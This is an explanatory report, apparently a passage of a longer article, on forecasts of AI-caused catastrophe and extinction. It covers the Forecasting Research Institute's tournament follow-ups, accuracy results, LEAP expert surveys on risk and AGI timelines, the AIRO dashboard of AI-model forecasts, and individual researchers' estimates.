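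A yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would barely change. A no would narrow it, since Yael would find several years without such a discovery reassuring. The researchers combined the two forecasts of a yes into a single probability of about 22% and calculated that the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 1.2 points. Weighting the two gaps in the table by that probability gives about 21.7, a reduction of only 1 point. The two results seem to differ because the researchers measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale, as 5.35%, and then applied that percentage to the original gap.

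The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but put the chance of a yes at only 1%. Consistency also limits how far sceptics can expect to move, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise their estimate to 1% (10% of 1% is already 0.1%). Large expected changes therefore had to come mainly from the concerned group. They put the chance of a yes at 25% but disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem.

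These results show that no single near-term question FRI tested could settle much of the dispute. Several surprises together might have a larger effect, but FRI never asked about combinations of events.

The conditional forecasts were also fragile. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes was 37% in the ten-minute version, but 17% when participants spent about an hour on it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet some lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. When the researchers resampled the 11 participants in each group to see how much the question rankings depended on chance, only a few questions kept a clear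 rank.

FRI looked for better questions in a separate project. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of events in which each event's probability depends on others. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters took part between May 2022 and October 2023. The final question was whether AI would cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus then opened this question to public forecasts, along with the four nearer-term questions that were most informative about it.

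### Agreement over a longer period

The groups agreed more about the long run than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when FRI asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, the sceptics' median answer was 2450, with three answering "never", and the concerned group's median was 2045.

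Rosenberg and colleagues asked some of the sceptics why so much time would pass between the two. The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still require people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities to gain power. They also thought society might choose not to use the AI it had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that developers would create such AI by 2100 but that it would not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

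A participant suggested asking about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

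The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The two groups' totals are fairly close, but the concerned group expected most of the danger this century and the sceptics expected most of it later. This fits the results of the XPT's follow-up survey.

Some of the agreement comes from adding together very different outcomes. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being. Nobody has shown that people can forecast such events a thousand years ahead, so the totals are better evidence of the sceptics' general attitude to AI than of the actual risk. Several sceptics said they considered even a 1% risk far too high.

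The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The median forecast that world growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and the two groups' individual forecasts did not overlap. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of existential catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Because some saw explosive growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI and others as a sign that people had learned to control it, agreeing about growth would not lead them to agree about the risk.

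### Different starting points

The remaining explanation is that the groups reasoned differently about unfamiliar events. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that humans had often driven large mammals extinct after arriving in their habitats. They thought it would be surprising if humanity kept its position alongside something much more intelligent.

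One concerned participant explained that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned forecasters list the things that must go right for it to survive. With four independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives about a 6% chance of survival. Both groups may accept that long chains of events are unlikely and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether extinction or survival requires such a chain.

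The questions about people changing their minds give this explanation some support, since each group would learn most if people who currently agreed with it changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat a change of mind by someone whose judgement they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, and were not simply planning to follow their peers. Participants trusted the other side's judgement less.

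Still, the researchers inferred these broader differences mainly from comments and calls, and did not test whether the same people reason differently about subjects other than AI. The participants also disagreed a lot within each group, so two worldviews may be too few to describe them. The blog post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* points to a related problem with the method. FRI compared people's views by asking them all the same conditional questions, but people who disagree often see the world differently and may not divide the problem into the same questions.

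## How the forecasts have fared, and what forecasters say in 2026

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores short-run forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

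Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on four measures, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth measure is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

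| AI measure | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

If the four results were independent, their ratios could be multiplied, and someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models drove all four results, so the evidence is much weaker than that. Counting them as a single result of average strength would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

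The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in those forecasts, too, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their predictions.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which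 made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field.

### Accuracy across all subjects

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

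Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

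The correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 was close to zero, and not statistically significant, for every risk that FRI examined.

### What the surprise about AI says about extinction

An estimate of extinction risk depends on views about when powerful AI will arrive and what will happen once it does. Benchmark results provide direct evidence about the timing, but much less about whether developers could control such a system, whether governments would restrict it, or whether it could kill people in remote places.

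The survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the timing of AGI could matter. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% in the survey. That was still half of the 2% that the experts who took the survey had given in the tournament, without any assumption about AGI. The superforecasters might have gone higher if they had assumed AGI as early as 2030, because more of the century would remain for something to go wrong.

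A reasonable counterargument is that a forecaster who expects the world to change slowly may underestimate both the speed of AI and its dangers, so a mistake about one is a reason to distrust their forecast of the other. Speed may also add to the danger directly. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters surveyed in 2026 agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives policymakers and society less time to adapt.

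The counterargument justifies raising the estimates somewhat, but it does not establish by how much. It applies to the experts' figures as well as the superforecasters', because the experts were also surprised. The lack of correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk is only weak evidence against it, because FRI's accuracy scores combine many subjects, and people who did especially well on AI might still differ from the rest in their beliefs about risk.

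### Expert estimates of catastrophe in 2026

FRI now tracks opinion through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the ninth survey, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked about an AI-caused catastrophe. It used essentially the same definition as the XPT, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

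The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

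| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 experts gave much lower estimates for 2050 and 2100 than the 2022 experts, but the two panels differ, so the drop does not show that experts became less worried. The XPT relied on about 30 AI specialists who had volunteered for months of debate, while LEAP's panel also includes industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The figures for 2030 are nearly equal, but the XPT experts were looking eight years ahead and the LEAP experts less than five. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the LEAP estimate implies about 50% more risk per year.

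For 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' estimates are close to those of the 2022 superforecasters if AI progress is slow, and to those of the 2022 experts if it is rapid. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress could therefore produce a gap about as large as the tournament's. But it probably was not the main cause of that gap, because the 2022 groups' extinction estimates still differed by a factor of six when both assumed AGI by 2070.

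FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for catastrophe, so it does not show whether superforecasters have moved closer to them. It does give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%. Participants most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters evidently do not think AI is harmless, but a disaster that kills 50 people is far smaller than one that kills 800 million. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything on that scale could happen.

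The two groups also agreed that there was a 50% chance the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

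Other surveys produce far higher figures because they count much smaller events as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued. Their examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a financial loss could qualify even if nobody died. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

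### Dates for advanced AI

The two groups' expectations about timing have moved closer together. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which gave results from LEAP's eighth survey, run from 20 April to 11 May. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

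Participants first estimated the chance that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the dates by which forecasters thought it more likely than not. An expert who held all the median views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The question is also about what the panel will believe, which may differ from what is true. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after mishandling a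 question framed this way.

In the XPT, the median expert expected advanced AI in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060. The definitions differ, so the superforecasters' apparent shift of 13 years is only a rough guide. The superforecasters' 2022 forecasts also sometimes implied much later dates. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, had built a model that estimates when developers will have enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the model gives a date of about 2090 when the superforecasters' median forecasts are used as inputs. Cotra's own estimate was 2050 when she made it in 2020, and 2040 when she updated it in 2022.

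LEAP provides better evidence of a change because FRI asked the same people one question twice, about nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The superforecasters were still more optimistic about the consequences, with about 70% expecting AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

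Even the newer forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. FRI asked for the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

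### Risk forecasts from AI models

On 11 September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. FRI picks the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with at most one per model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

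According to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. FRI repeats the exercise every week and publishes the median of the four forecasts. Models can answer many more questions than human forecasters, and FRI can quickly see how new events change their answers.

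The first forecasts, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The medians are well above those of the LEAP experts for 2050 and 2100, and close to those of the XPT's AI experts for all three dates.

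That resemblance is weak support for the XPT experts. Models that search the web can find published estimates, including FRI's own, and may partly repeat them. The four models also come from only two companies, so their forecasts are not four independent opinions.

FRI bases its case for trusting the models on their record with ordinary questions. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting ability. But such tests hardly measure skill at estimating rare events. If one model gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.47% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and no catastrophe occurs, their Brier scores differ by about 0.00002. Moving an ordinary forecast from 50% to 51% can change the score by about 0.01, roughly 450 times as much. A model could therefore rank first on the benchmark while badly misjudging small probabilities.

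Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that extinction from AI has no comparable past cases applies to AI forecasters too. Tetlock has argued that forecasters can find precedents even for surprises such as the Soviet collapse or the Arab Spring. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those events are far less unusual than extinction from AI. They also reject the precedents proposed for AI extinction, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution.

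The blogger Scott Alexander discusses two further weaknesses in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. AIRO includes such questions. When each model assumed unusually fast progress over the next six months, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, but FRI's earlier finding is a reason to treat that number cautiously.

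The second weakness is that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of math problems, that year, but it did solve one. Some of the experts Alexander mentions doubt that these underestimates show a general problem. Participants in FRI's 2023 study had expected to learn little about existential risk from a success of this kind.

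### Personal estimates from AI researchers

Some AI researchers give much higher figures than any of these medians. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as Shendruk (2026) reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. The median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance to a much broader event, the death of a tenth of humanity, over a period more than twice as long.

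Hubinger's post followed another Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning about superintelligence. Hubinger said that current risks were low. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) describes his figure as the danger without proper safeguards. If he meant it that way, it is closer to LEAP's conditional forecasts than to its overall ones. But even assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert gave a catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050.

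Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave no number but said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone, so his statement is hard to compare with Hubinger's or the panel's.

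Shendruk objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and gives a claim authority that no data support. The newsletter also restates Hubinger's decade as ending in 2030 rather than 2036, which shows how easily such numbers change when repeated. The objection about data applies to the panels too, but they have the advantage that FRI asks everyone the same defined question and reports the median answer. The personal estimates that reach the news come from people who chose to speak out and are likely to be more worried than average. However, a median hides disagreement, and researchers inside the leading companies may know things about unreleased models that most panellists do not.

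### Questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so the answer depends on one philosopher's opinion of what counts as AGI. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, since they gave it nine times the probability, but if he doesn't, that would favour the superforecasters only slightly, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

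Answers to other questions may be harder to dispute. These questions include how much the US spends on computer research and development, what share of adults in the rich countries of the OECD are working or looking for work, and what share of US output comes from software and information services. They bear on whether AI will transform the economy quickly, which the benchmark results could not settle.

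The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will also resolve, but if none occurs, the result will barely distinguish the groups, because superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would cause no catastrophe by then and experts gave 99.65%. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn more by checking whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years have different views about extinction from everyone else.
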